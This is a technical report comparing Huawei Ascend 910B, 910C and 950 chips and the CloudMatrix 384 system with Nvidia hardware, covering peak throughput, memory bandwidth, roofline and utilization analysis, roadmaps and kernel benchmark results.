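# Estimating the real-world AI performance of Huawei Ascend chips and CloudMatrix systems

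## The chips, the system and the measures

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI accelerators, chips that train and run large AI models. US export controls keep Nvidia's most capable chips out of China, and two Ascend chips, the 910B and the 910C, have become the main domestic alternative. Huawei also builds the CloudMatrix 384, a 16-rack machine whose network connects 384 of the 910C chips closely enough for software to treat them as one computer.

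Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, put the peak performance of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system at 300 PFLOPS in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training (one PFLOPS is 10^15 arithmetic operations a second). Nvidia's competing system, the GB200 NVL72, reaches about 180 PFLOPS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Huawei's entire 2026 output will provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

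Both can be true, because one figure compares two machines and the other compares everything the two companies make. Huawei's system has 300 PFLOPS across 384 Ascend chips, or 0.78 per chip, while Nvidia's has 180 across 72 chips, or 2.5 per chip. Huawei's system has 5.3 times as many chips, each 31% as fast, which gives it 1.67 times the total PFLOPS. Huawei chose to wire more chips into one system, which doesn't increase the total number of chips it makes.

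One machine's lead counts for little in total computing power. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had more than 1,000 supernodes (its word for such machines) with the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If there are 1,000 and each holds the full 384 chips, they have a combined peak of 300,000 PFLOPS. Nvidia could match that with 120,000 GB200-generation chips, about 2% of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects it to produce in 2026, most of them newer and faster types.

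Huawei made this trade deliberately. According to Caixin Global's *Huawei Bets on Chip Clusters to Rival Nvidia* (2025), Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told reporters in September 2025 that under US sanctions the company relies increasingly on clusters of weaker chips to reach similar computing capability.

### Which part is which

Huawei's chip names are easy to confuse. The company launched a chip called the Ascend 910 in 2019. The 910B, which reached customers in 2023, is a substantially different design that Huawei sells for both training and inference. The 910C puts two logic dies of the 910B class into one package. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper on the system by Huawei's engineers, calls the 910C just "Ascend 910" and dates it to 2024. A reader who looks up that name and finds the 2019 chip's specifications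 will get the wrong peak performance, memory and number of dies.

The system has several names too. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a keynote on Huawei's product plans, Xu (2025) called the 384-chip hardware the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD and said it launched in March 2025. Huawei uses "CloudMatrix384" for the cloud service that runs on this hardware, but most outside analysts use "CloudMatrix 384" for the hardware as well. Huawei intends the hardware for training and serving large models, and had deployed more than 300 of these systems to over 20 customers by the time of the keynote.

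The Ascend 950 series followed in 2026, in two versions that use the same logic die but different memory. Xu announced the 950PR for the first quarter, to process users' prompts and run recommendation systems (the software that picks which products or videos to show someone). The 950DT, for generating text and for training, was due in the fourth quarter. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter, as planned. The first cluster built on the 950DT began operating in mid-November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Huawei also scheduled the launch of a cloud service on the 950 series for 30 September in China and 30 November elsewhere, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

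Comparisons set these parts against a handful of Nvidia chips, which differ from one another as much as they do from Ascend.

| Nvidia part | In use from | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | The generation before the H100, and a common yardstick for the 910B |
| H100 | 2022 | The standard unit for counting AI compute |
| H800 | 2023 | An H100 with slower links between chips, for the Chinese market |
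| H20 | 2024 | A chip for China with much less arithmetic but fast memory |
| H200 | 2024 | The H100's logic with larger and faster memory |
| GB200 | late 2024 | A module with one ordinary processor and two Blackwell chips |
| B300 | 2025 | An upgraded Blackwell chip, Epoch AI's comparison for the 950DT |

The result can depend on which chip the 910C is compared with. In arithmetic, it looks strong beside an H20 and weak beside a B300. A figure "per GB200" may cover two chips rather than one, because the 72 Blackwell chips in an NVL72 sit on 36 GB200 modules.

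### Inside the package

"Chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that a customer buys. An AI package holds one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and stacks of memory, which hold the model and feed it to the logic dies. According to Epoch AI, manufacturing equipment limits a logic die to about 850 square millimetres, so designers place several side by side to get more computing power in one package. The 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The 950 also has two, but each is only about 400 square millimetres, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect.

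Zuo and colleagues describe the 910C as a package with two identical logic dies. Each die has 24 cores for multiplying matrices, which is most of the work in a language model, and 48 cores for simpler element-by-element operations. The dies share eight memory stacks and exchange data over a connection within the package. A CloudMatrix 384 therefore contains 384 packages but 768 logic dies. Huawei's engineers sometimes count packages and sometimes count dies, so a calculation that mixes the two will be wrong by a factor of two. In this report, an NPU (neural processing unit, Huawei's term for an AI accelerator) is one package.

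The memory in most leading AI chips is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Manufacturers stack memory dies and place the stack right next to the logic, on a base layer with thousands of very fine wires. The memory's capacity, in gigabytes, determines how large a model fits on the chip. Its bandwidth, in terabytes per second, determines how quickly the logic can read the model, and for some work bandwidth matters more than arithmetic speed. The 950PR has 128 GB at 1.6 TB/s and the 950DT has 144 GB at 4 TB/s. Xu called both kinds of memory HBM. Epoch AI doubts this for the 950PR because a purported photograph of the package shows the memory too far from the logic for HBM, and the low bandwidth is consistent with a cheaper type closer to what laptops and phones use.

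The remaining component is the links between chips. No large model is trained on a single chip, and the biggest do not fit on one, so chips must constantly exchange intermediate results. The group of chips connected by a system's fastest network is called its scale-up domain. This domain contains 384 chips in the CloudMatrix and 72 in the NVL72. Traffic beyond it travels over a separate, slower network.

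### Training, prefill and decode

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the chips run huge batches of text through the model, compare its predictions with the actual next tokens, and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that encode what it has learned. Training keeps the arithmetic units busy and uses thousands of chips working together for weeks.

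Inference, the use of a trained model, has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the user's prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available at once, so the chip can fetch a weight from memory and apply it to thousands of tokens before fetching the next. During decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the chip must read the weights again, along with the stored record of the conversation so far (the KV cache), and it does little arithmetic per byte read. Operators therefore decode for many users together, so that one read of the weights serves all of them. This slows each user's output, which engineers measure as time per output token (TPOT). At a TPOT of 50 milliseconds, each user receives 20 tokens a second.

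Most large models released recently are mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of the network into sub-networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters (weights) but uses only 37 billion for each token, choosing 8 of 256 experts in each layer that has them. Huawei's own Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion and uses 39 billion. The amount of arithmetic depends on the parameters used for each token, so calculating DeepSeek-R1's workload from all 671 billion overstates it 18-fold. Memory must still hold all the parameters, because any expert may be needed next.

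Operators usually spread the experts over many chips and send each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs, which is called expert parallelism. Zuo and colleagues report that DeepSeek served its models on H800s, using groups of 32 chips for prefill and 144 for decode. Their own CloudMatrix setup spreads the experts over 320 dies, with one expert on each die. Spreading the experts out reduces memory traffic on each chip but increases traffic between chips, so any comparison of inference speed has to account for the network.

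### The roofline

Two ceilings limit a chip's speed on a given task: the rate at which its logic can calculate and the rate at which its memory can deliver data. The roofline rule takes the lower of them:

attainable throughput = min(P, B × I)

P is peak throughput, B is memory bandwidth, and I is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations the task performs for each byte it moves from memory.

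The two versions of the Ascend 950 share a die and therefore a peak of 1 PFLOPS, or 1,000 TFLOPS, in the 8-bit format FP8. An FP8 weight occupies one byte, and for each token the chip performs two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. When the chip runs an ordinary model without experts and decodes for 64 users at once, it performs 128 operations per byte. The 950PR can then reach 1.6 TB/s × 128 = 205 TFLOPS and the 950DT 4 TB/s × 128 = 512 TFLOPS. When either chip reads a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the intensity rises to 8,000 operations per byte. Memory could in principle support well over 10,000 TFLOPS at that intensity, so the arithmetic peak of 1,000 TFLOPS becomes the limit. The 950DT is therefore up to 2.5 times as fast in decode but no faster in prefill, even though both chips have the same peak throughput.

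Mixture-of-experts models make decode harder. If each token is routed to 8 of 256 experts, each expert receives an average of only two tokens from a batch of 64. The intensity in those layers falls from 128 to 4, and the 950DT's ceiling drops to 16 TFLOPS. To bring the intensity back to 128, an operator needs about 2,000 tokens in the batch, which means pooling users across many chips.

The rule gives a generous upper bound. The example leaves out the KV cache, which differs for every user and so must be read separately for each one, however large the batch. It also leaves out the links between chips and any time the software wastes. Real programs run below the roofline, and the gap can only be found by measurement.

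### From peak to effective compute

For training, the usual measurement is model FLOPs utilization, or MFU: the useful arithmetic that a model requires per second, divided by the peak throughput of the chips in use. A common approximation counts six operations per active parameter for each training token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. This gives

MFU = 6 × active parameters × tokens per second ÷ (number of chips × peak per chip)

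Suppose a CloudMatrix 384 trains a model with 37 billion active parameters at an illustrative 400,000 tokens a second. Training at this rate takes 6 × 37 billion × 400,000 operations a second, or 89 PFLOPS. If the system's peak is 300 PFLOPS, the MFU is 30%. This percentage is meaningful only if the peak is for the number format used in the training run. MFU is typically much lower during decode, for the reason shown by the roofline, so a low figure there need not indicate bad software.

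MFU is normally measured while everything works, but large clusters also stop when a chip or an optical cable fails. The operators then restart from the last saved copy of the model and repeat the work lost since then. Availability is the share of elapsed time in which the cluster makes progress, so a run that loses 3 days out of 30 has an availability of 90%. Vendors use the word more loosely. TechNode reports a Huawei figure of 99.8% for the coming Ascend 960 supernode, in a passage about its optical parts. A figure for working hardware can exclude the hours that a training run spends recovering. MFU computed from all the tokens in a run and its full calendar length already includes the stoppages, so adjusting it for availability would count them twice.

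Multiplying these quantities together gives effective compute, the arithmetic that the hardware delivers in use:

effective compute = peak per chip × utilization × availability × number of working chips

At 30% utilization and 90% availability, the illustrative CloudMatrix would deliver about 80 of its 300 peak PFLOPS. An NVL72, with a peak of 180 PFLOPS, would match that at 47% utilization and 95% availability, and exceed it at higher utilization. The machine with the lower peak can therefore deliver more computation even if both specifications are correct, depending on utilization and availability, which no data sheet lists.

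The evidence weakens along this chain. Huawei publishes peak throughput, which anyone with a chip can test. Utilization and availability can be measured for a particular run on a particular cluster, though Huawei's own engineers often do the measuring. The number of working chips has to be estimated, because Huawei doesn't publish a full count of the chips it makes. Epoch AI works backwards from the memory available to Huawei, including a smuggled portion that Epoch calls highly speculative. National figures for utilization and availability are also estimates, because they assume that a few published runs resemble all the unpublished ones. Epoch's figure of under 4% avoids that assumption by multiplying only peak throughput and the number of chips. Epoch expects Huawei's realized performance to be lower than this measure suggests, because CANN, the software layer for programming Ascend chips,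 is far less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA.

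## Putting the specifications on one footing

An estimate of effective compute starts from the peak throughput of one chip. Figures for the 910C range from 379 to about 1,500 TFLOPS. The hardware is nearly the same in each case, but the sources count different things. Five adjustments remove most of the spread.

### Five adjustments

Chip specifications first need to be put on a per-package basis, because some sources give them per die. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the 910C at 378.9 TFLOPS in the 16-bit format FP16, with 64 GB of memory at 1.6 TB/s. Those values are per die, so the two-die package has 757.8 TFLOPS, 128 GB and 3.2 TB/s. Huawei's software also counts dies. According to Huawei's *Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD*, a job can use up to 16 "processors" on a server with eight 910C modules. This ambiguity may have misled CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University,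 which concluded that Huawei had cut the top 910C back to the level of a 910B because its documented core count had changed from 50 to 24. But each 910C die has 24 matrix cores, so the revised entry may cover only one die. Nvidia caused similar confusion when it announced its Rubin system as the NVL144, counting dies, and later renamed it NVL72, counting packages.

The next step is to compare dense peaks, which assume no speedup from skipping zeros. Recent Nvidia chips can skip half the multiplications in a model whose weights contain zeros in a regular pattern, and data sheets often print the doubled speed. Chiao (2023), in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, marks such figures with an asterisk and tells readers to halve them. For the H100, 1,979 TFLOPS is both the dense FP8 peak and the sparse 16-bit peak. Mistaking it for the dense 16-bit peak would halve every Ascend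 chip's apparent performance relative to the H100.

The compared figures must also use the same number format. The 910B and 910C handle 16-bit formats and INT8 (8-bit integers), but not FP8 or FP4. The 950 adds both, along with HiF8, Huawei's own 8-bit format. The H100 and H200 have FP8, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips have FP8 and FP4. TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 950 vs Nvidia H200 vs AMD MI300 Instinct* compares the 950's 1 PFLOPS in FP8 with the H200's 241 TFLOPS in FP16, which makes Huawei's chip look four times as fast. The H200's matrix units reach about 1,979 TFLOPS in FP8, so the 950 is about half as fast in that format.

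Link bandwidth figures also need converting to a common basis, because some vendors add the two directions together. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives 784 GB/s for the 910C, while Zuo and colleagues give 196 GB/s per die in one direction, or 392 GB/s for the package. Huawei advertises 2 TB/s for the 950, which is almost certainly a two-way figure, equivalent to about 1.0 TB/s one-way. That is slightly more than the 0.9 TB/s one-way that Epoch AI gives for a Blackwell chip, not more than twice as much, as the published figures suggest.

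Finally, the specifications depend on which variant the customer gets. "910B" covers at least four models. CSET puts the fastest at 400 TFLOPS, with 64 GB of memory at 1.6 TB/s. The 910B4 has 280 TFLOPS, with half the memory at half the bandwidth. The 950 also varies, because Huawei sorts both dies and memory by quality. *Ascend 910*, Lockwood's reference page on the chips, takes the versions from Huawei's white paper. The best 950DT has 1,034 TFLOPS in FP8, in line with the 1 PFLOPS that Huawei announced, but Huawei's current systems use slower ones. Huawei lists 58.8 PFLOPS across 64 chips for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, or 919 TFLOPS each, and 6.43 PFLOPS across eight chips for the Atlas 650E server, or 804 TFLOPS each. Both systems use chips with 96 GB of memory instead of 144 GB. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, tested a 950PR with 28 matrix cores and 128 GB, which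 matches neither of the white paper's two versions.

### Why the 910C has four different peaks

After these adjustments, sources still put the 910C's 16-bit peak between 752 and 800 TFLOPS. Zuo and colleagues never state the peak, but they report prefill throughput of 6,688 tokens a second per chip and 4.45 tokens a second per TFLOPS. Dividing the first figure by the second implies a peak of about 1,504 TFLOPS in INT8, or 752 at 16 bits if the chip runs half as fast at that precision. Patel and colleagues' 300 PFLOPS for 384 chips comes to 781 TFLOPS each. Doubling Xue and colleagues' figure gives 758, and Tom's Hardware reports "up to 800".

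CSET's formula for the 910B's peak helps to explain the differences:

peak in TFLOPS = 8,704 × number of cores × clock speed in GHz ÷ 1,000

The 8,704 is the number of operations each core performs per clock cycle. CSET found that Huawei's peak for the 910B includes both the matrix units and the less powerful vector units, while its peak for the original 910 included only the matrix units. Xue and colleagues count only the matrix units, and their figures imply 8,192 operations per cycle. If the 910C's dies work the same way, small changes in the assumptions reproduce all four peaks.

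| Cores per die | Clock | Units counted | Result for two dies | Published or implied figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.80 GHz | Matrix and vector | 752 | 752, Zuo and colleagues |
| 25 | 1.85 GHz | Matrix only | 758 | 758, Xue and colleagues |
| 25 | 1.80 GHz | Matrix and vector | 783 | 781, Patel and colleagues |
| 25 | 1.85 GHz | Matrix and vector | 805 | "up to 800", Tom's Hardware |

The clock speeds here are inferred, so the match doesn't prove that each source made these assumptions, but it suggests that the sources differ on versions and counting rules rather than on how the chip works. For the CloudMatrix, 752 is the better figure, because it comes from Huawei's engineers and fits the 24 cores per die that they describe. Using 781 instead changes the result by only 4%.

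The usual Nvidia figures count only matrix units. Counted the same way, a 910C with 24 cores per die falls to 708 TFLOPS at 16 bits, and the 32-core 950PR falls from 486 to about 433. Few published comparisons make this correction, so the table below keeps Huawei's way of counting, which raises the Ascend figures by 6% to 12% at 16 bits.

### The specification table

All peaks are dense TFLOPS per package, and link bandwidth is one-way. "Est." marks a third-party estimate or a value calculated from other figures. A dash means the sources in that row give no value.

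| Chip | 16-bit | FP8 | FP4 | Memory, GB | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Link, TB/s | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B, fastest model | 400 est. | none | none | 64 | 1.6 | 0.2–0.4 est. | CSET; link calculated below |
| 910C | 752–781 est. | none (INT8: 1,504 est.) | none | 128 | 3.2 | 0.39 | Zuo and colleagues; Patel and colleagues; Tom's Hardware |
| 950PR, 32 cores | 486 | 919 | 1,784 | 128 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Lockwood |
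| 950DT, fastest version | 547 | 1,034 | 2,007 | 144 | 4.0 | 1.0 | Lockwood |
| A100 | 312 | none | none | 80 est. | 2.0 | – | CSET; memory explained below |
| H20 | 148 est. | 296 est. | none | – | – | – | Calculated below |
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 est. | 3.35 | – | CSET; Epoch AI; memory explained below |
| H200 | 989 est. | 1,979 est. | none | 141 | 4.9 | – | TechRadar; peaks from the H100 |
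| B200 | 2,250–2,500 | 4,500–5,000 est. | 9,000–10,000 est. | 192 | 8 | 0.9 | Tom's Hardware; Epoch AI |
| B300 | – | – | 13,500 | 288 | 8 | 0.9 | Epoch AI; memory explained below |

Huawei has never published a specification for the 910B chip itself, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). That paper repeats a third-party estimate of 392 GB/s for the 910B's links without saying whether it covers one direction or both, so the table gives a range. The memory bandwidths of the A100 and H100 come from *SGEMM-cube* (2025). Their memory sizes, both 80 GB, are those of their Chinese-market versions, the A800 (from *SMC-AI*, 2026) and the H800 (from Zuo and colleagues). The H200 has the H100's logic, so it should have the same peak speeds. The B200's FP8 and FP4 values assume that speed doubles each time the number of bits halves. Spheron's *Huawei Ascend 950 vs NVIDIA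 B300 and B200* (2026) supplies the B300's memory size and puts its dense FP4 speed at 1.5 times that of standard Blackwell. This implies 9,000 TFLOPS for the B200, at the low end of the range.

The H20 estimate comes from Huawei's claim that its Atlas 350, an accelerator card with a 28-core 950PR, is 2.87 times as fast as an H20. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) reports this claim alongside the card's FP4 speed of 1.56 PFLOPS, but the H20 doesn't support FP4, so the ratio must compare speeds in another format. The card reaches 425 TFLOPS at 16 bits. If the ratio compares 16-bit speeds, the H20 reaches 425 ÷ 2.87 = 148 TFLOPS. The H200's 989 TFLOPS is 6.7 times that, which agrees with McGuire's statement in *China’s AI Chip Deficit* that the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power.

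The table omits chip power because the available ratings cover different amounts of hardware. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* repeats an estimate of 400 W for the 910B chip alone. Lockwood gives under 600 W for the whole Atlas 350 card. Huawei's maximum for the Atlas 650E is 14.5 kW, which includes two ordinary processors and 30 fans and works out to 1.8 kW for each of its eight chips. Comparing the 400 W with the 1.8 kW would make the newer chip appear to use far more power than it does.

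### TPP and H100-equivalents

Analysts often reduce a chip's arithmetic to one number. US export controls use total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies peak operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in the format. This makes an operation on 16 bits count twice as much as one on 8 bits:

- 910C: 752 × 16 = 12,032
- H100: 989 × 16 = 15,824
- 950, at Huawei's announced FP8 peak: 1,000 × 8 = 8,000

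An H100-equivalent expresses a chip's peak performance as a fraction of an H100's. Epoch AI divides the chip's FP8 peak by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS. If the chip lacks FP8, Epoch divides its 16-bit peak by the H100's 989 TFLOPS instead. The 910C, which lacks FP8, is 752 ÷ 989 = 0.76 H100-equivalents, or 0.79 with the higher peak of 781 TFLOPS. The 950 is 1,000 ÷ 1,979 = 0.51.

The 950 scores lower than the older 910C because it does less arithmetic per second. At 16 bits, even the fastest 950DT does 27% less than a 910C, and at 8 bits it does 31% less. Its logic dies have about 40% less area in total, and Huawei used some of the remaining area for hardware that makes the chip easier to program, according to Epoch AI. Epoch converts the two chips in different formats, but this makes little difference because the H100 also doubles its speed from 16 bits to 8.

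The ranking depends on what the customer needs:

| Chip, as a fraction of an H100 | 16-bit arithmetic | 8-bit arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 0.76–0.79 | 0.76 (INT8) | 0.96 |
| 950PR, 32 cores | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 950DT, fastest version | 0.55 | 0.52 | 1.19 |

The 950DT has more memory bandwidth than the 910C and the H100, while the 950PR has the least of the four. The new chips also benefit from supporting FP4. A 910C has to run a 4-bit model in INT8, at up to 1,504 TFLOPS, whereas the fastest 950DT can run it in FP4 at 2,007. The H100 also lacks FP4 and would run the model in FP8 at 1,979 TFLOPS, about as fast as the 950DT. A B300, at 13,500 TFLOPS, is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT.

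FP8 matters most in training, because INT8 can often replace it for inference. Zuo and colleagues converted DeepSeek-R1 to INT8, and its scores on 16 benchmarks stayed close to those of DeepSeek's official service. Developers seldom train large models in INT8, however. If an H100 trains in FP8 while a 910C has to use a 16-bit format, the 910C has only 752 ÷ 1,979 = 0.38 of the H100's peak throughput, which puts it behind the fastest 950DT at 0.52. The usual figure of 0.76 for the 910C applies when both chips use formats of the same width.

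### Ridge points

A chip's ridge point is its peak throughput divided by its memory bandwidth. On the roofline, this is the arithmetic intensity at which the limit switches from memory to arithmetic. At 16 bits, in operations per byte:

- 910C: 752 ÷ 3.2 = 235 (244 with the peak of 781)
- H100: 989 ÷ 3.35 = 295
- B200: 2,500 ÷ 8 = 313 (281 with the lower peak)

In a dense model, each 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and requires two operations per token, so the intensity equals the number of tokens that share one read of the weights. A 910C needs a batch of about 235 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit, and an H100 needs 295.

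When the three chips decode for 100 users at once, memory limits the 910C to at most 320 TFLOPS, the H100 to 335 and the B200 to 800, so the 910C almost matches the H100. During prefill, when the chips read a 4,000-token prompt, arithmetic is the limit and each can approach its peak, so the 910C has only 76% of the H100's speed. The B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the 910C in decode and 3.3 times as fast in prefill.

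A low ridge point therefore suits decode, especially in long conversations, and a high one suits prefill and training. The 910C's ridge point falls between those of the two 950s, which are 137 for the fastest 950DT and 304 for the 32-core 950PR. The ridge point describes only the balance between a chip's compute and its memory bandwidth. The B200 has the highest ridge point of the three chips above and is still the fastest at both jobs.

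Mixture-of-experts models that use 8 of 256 experts per token raise the thresholds 32-fold, to about 7,500 tokens per batch for a 910C and 9,400 for an H100. A single 4,000-token prompt gives each expert only 125 tokens, which is too few for either chip, so operators have to process several prompts together even in prefill. Zuo and colleagues used batches of 16,384 tokens per chip.

### The roadmaps to 2028

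Both companies have announced chips through 2028. The table uses FP4, the format in which Nvidia's lead is greatest.

| Chip | Due | FP4, PFLOPS | Memory bandwidth, TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | In use since 2025 | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 35 est. | 22 |
| Ascend 950DT | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 2 | 4 |
| Ascend 960 | From first quarter of 2027 | 4 | 9.6 |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra | 2028 | 38 est. (35–70) | 31 est. (22–41) |
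| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 8 | 14.4 |

The Nvidia figures come from Epoch AI or are calculated from its ratios, and the Ascend figures come from Tom's Hardware's account of Huawei's 2025 roadmap. Rubin's peak is uncertain because Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster* gives 3,600 PFLOPS for a 72-package Rubin system, or 50 PFLOPS per package rather than 35.

McGuire puts Nvidia's current lead at about five times, and Epoch puts it at about seven. Much of the difference comes from the choice of Huawei chip. A B300 has a TPP of 13,500 × 4 = 54,000, which is 4.5 times that of a 910C but 6.75 times that of a 950. Both sources expect the lead to reach about 17 times in 2027, which is consistent with 35 PFLOPS for Rubin and 2 PFLOPS for the 950.

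Lockwood reports that Huawei has since changed its schedule, in September 2026 bringing the first version of the 960 forward by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027. If it arrives then with the 4 PFLOPS first announced, Rubin will lead by a factor of about 9 for most of the year. Epoch cites reports that Rubin Ultra has been delayed to 2028, which would also keep the gap from widening in 2027. The 970 could cut the lead to a factor of about 5, using Epoch's central estimate for Rubin Ultra, but Nvidia expects to begin shipping Feynman, the generation after Rubin, in the same year as the 970.

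The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller. Rubin has 2.3 times the bandwidth of the 960, and Rubin Ultra may have 2.2 times that of the 970. If these plans hold, Huawei's chips will compare best in decode for the remainder of the current roadmaps. The 970's arithmetic throughput will only approach that of the B200, which arrived four years earlier.

The chips that customers receive may also have lower peaks than Huawei announced. Huawei announced the 950 at 1 PFLOPS in FP8, but the systems it now lists use versions that are 8% and 20% slower. If the 960 fell short by the same percentages, its peak would be 3.2 to 3.7 PFLOPS in FP4.

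## Measuring one chip and its software

The 910C would reach its peak of 752 TFLOPS only if every matrix unit did useful work on every clock cycle. In real programs, one operation can reach 85% of that peak while another on the same chip reaches less than 1%, even if the second is running as fast as the hardware allows.

Engineers separate these cases by testing one kernel at a time. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. A language model runs as a long sequence of kernels, so slow kernels slow down the model. The model can still be slow when its kernels are fast, because chips also wait for each other and for the software that launches the work.

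### How data reaches the matrix units

Huawei calls the Ascend's matrix units "cube" units. Each can multiply two 16×16 blocks of numbers per clock cycle, according to *Vectorization Of Narrow Matrix Multiplication for Ascend AI Inference Acceleration* (2026). This takes 4,096 multiplications and as many additions, which add up to the 8,192 operations per cycle on which the published peaks are based.

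A cube unit can keep up this pace only if new blocks arrive as fast as it uses them. HBM can't deliver them that quickly, so the data passes through a series of smaller stores. *AMLA* (2025) gives their sizes for the 910C:

| Store | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 64 GB per die | The model and its data |
| L2 cache | 192 MB per die | Recently used data, shared by all cores |
| L1 | 512 KB per cube core | Blocks waiting for the cube unit |
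| L0A and L0B | 64 KB each per cube core | The two blocks being multiplied |
| L0C | 128 KB per cube core | Running totals of the result |
| Unified Buffer | 192 KB per vector core | Data for element-by-element work |

*Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a matrix multiplication in four steps. One transfer engine copies blocks of both input matrices from main memory into L1. Another moves smaller pieces of those blocks into L0A and L0B. The cube unit multiplies the pieces and adds the products to the totals in L0C, and a fourth unit writes the finished totals back to main memory.

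All four units can work at once on different blocks. Recent Nvidia chips have hardware that handles much of this coordination, but on an Ascend the programmer must explicitly code the transfers and the waits between them. If a kernel fetches a block and multiplies it before fetching the next one, the cube unit is idle much of the time.

The size of the blocks matters too. Suppose a kernel multiplies an M×K matrix by a K×N matrix in a 16-bit format, and builds the result in blocks of m×n numbers. Zhou's team gives the amount of data it has to read:

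bytes read = 2 × M × N × K × (1/m + 1/n)

The kernel reads less data when it uses larger blocks, but L0C limits their size. Each running total takes four bytes, so 128 KB holds a block of 128×256. The multiplication takes 2 × M × N × K operations, so with blocks of this size the kernel performs 85 operations for each byte it reads. At that ratio, one die's 1.6 TB/s of HBM bandwidth could support only 137 TFLOPS, compared with a peak of 376. Xue and colleagues list the L2 cache's bandwidth as 7.86 TB/s, enough for about 670 TFLOPS, so a kernel can approach the peak if most of its reads come from L2.

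On the 910B, the cube units and the vector units, which do the element-by-element work, sit in separate cores that can exchange data only through L2 or main memory, according to *Parallel Scan on Ascend AI Accelerators* (2025). The 910C works the same way. This is awkward for attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, because it alternates between cube and vector work and must send intermediate results through L2 or main memory at each switch.

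### Why the shape of a matrix matters

Two matrix multiplications can require the same amount of arithmetic but run at very different speeds. Zhou and colleagues compare a square case, in which M, N and K are all 4,096, with a skewed one, in which M is 256, N is about 65,000 and K is 4,096. Each requires 137 billion operations, which would take one 910C die 365 microseconds at its peak speed.

The skewed case has to move much more data. The three square matrices occupy 101 MB in a 16-bit format, which HBM can move in 63 microseconds. The skewed matrices occupy 573 MB, which takes 358 microseconds. To finish the skewed case in 365 microseconds, a kernel would have to run both the cube units and the memory at full speed, with almost perfect overlap. In practice, a fixed block size that brings the square case close to the peak leaves the skewed case far below both the compute and memory limits.

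Mixture-of-experts models often produce awkward matrix shapes, because the number of tokens sent to each expert changes from one batch to the next. Performance also depends on row length. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that Ascend's transfer engines work best when each row of a matrix is a multiple of 512 bytes long. A row of 4,096 16-bit numbers meets this condition, but the engine has to split a row of 4,097 into slower transfers.

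Better software can recover some of the loss. Zhou's team, from Nanjing University and Huawei, wrote a system that picks a method for each shape in advance. Across 80,000 shapes, it ran 1.85 times as fast on average as Huawei's tuned library. The speedup was smaller, between 1.09 and 1.48 times, in five complete recommendation models, which also spend time on other operations.

### What the tests found

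Huawei's CloudMatrix paper reports the most detailed kernel results for the 910C, all per die. Zuo and colleagues, from Huawei and the AI cloud company SiliconFlow, ran those tests. Xue's team at Pengcheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, tested both the 910B and the 910C.

| Operation | Format | Chip | Speed | Share of limit | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | FP16 | 910B | 259 TFLOPS | 88% of peak | Xue and colleagues |
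| Matrix multiplication | FP16 | 910C die | 324 TFLOPS | 85.5% of peak | Xue and colleagues |
| Four multiplications, each 7,168 × 4,096 × 8,192 | INT8 | 910C die | 622 TOPS est. | 82.7% of peak | Zuo and colleagues |
| Four multiplications, each 2,048 × 7,168 × 4,096 | INT8 | 910C die | 582 TOPS est. | 77.4% of peak | Zuo and colleagues |
| Attention, limited by arithmetic | BF16/FP16 | 910C die | 246 TFLOPS est. | 65.4% of peak | Zuo and colleagues |
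| Attention, limited by memory | – | 910C die | 1.35 TB/s est. | 84.1% of bandwidth | Zuo and colleagues |

TOPS is the integer counterpart of TFLOPS. Each estimate is a published percentage multiplied by one die's share of the 910C's implied peak or memory bandwidth.

For large matrix multiplications, Huawei's results and the outside ones agree reasonably well. The chip reaches roughly 77% to 88% of its peak, so the peak figure is realistic. The INT8 tests used only 12% to 20% of the memory bandwidth, which means arithmetic was the limit. But every dimension in those tests was at least 2,048, so they don't cover the narrow matrices that arise when the chip is decoding for only a few users.

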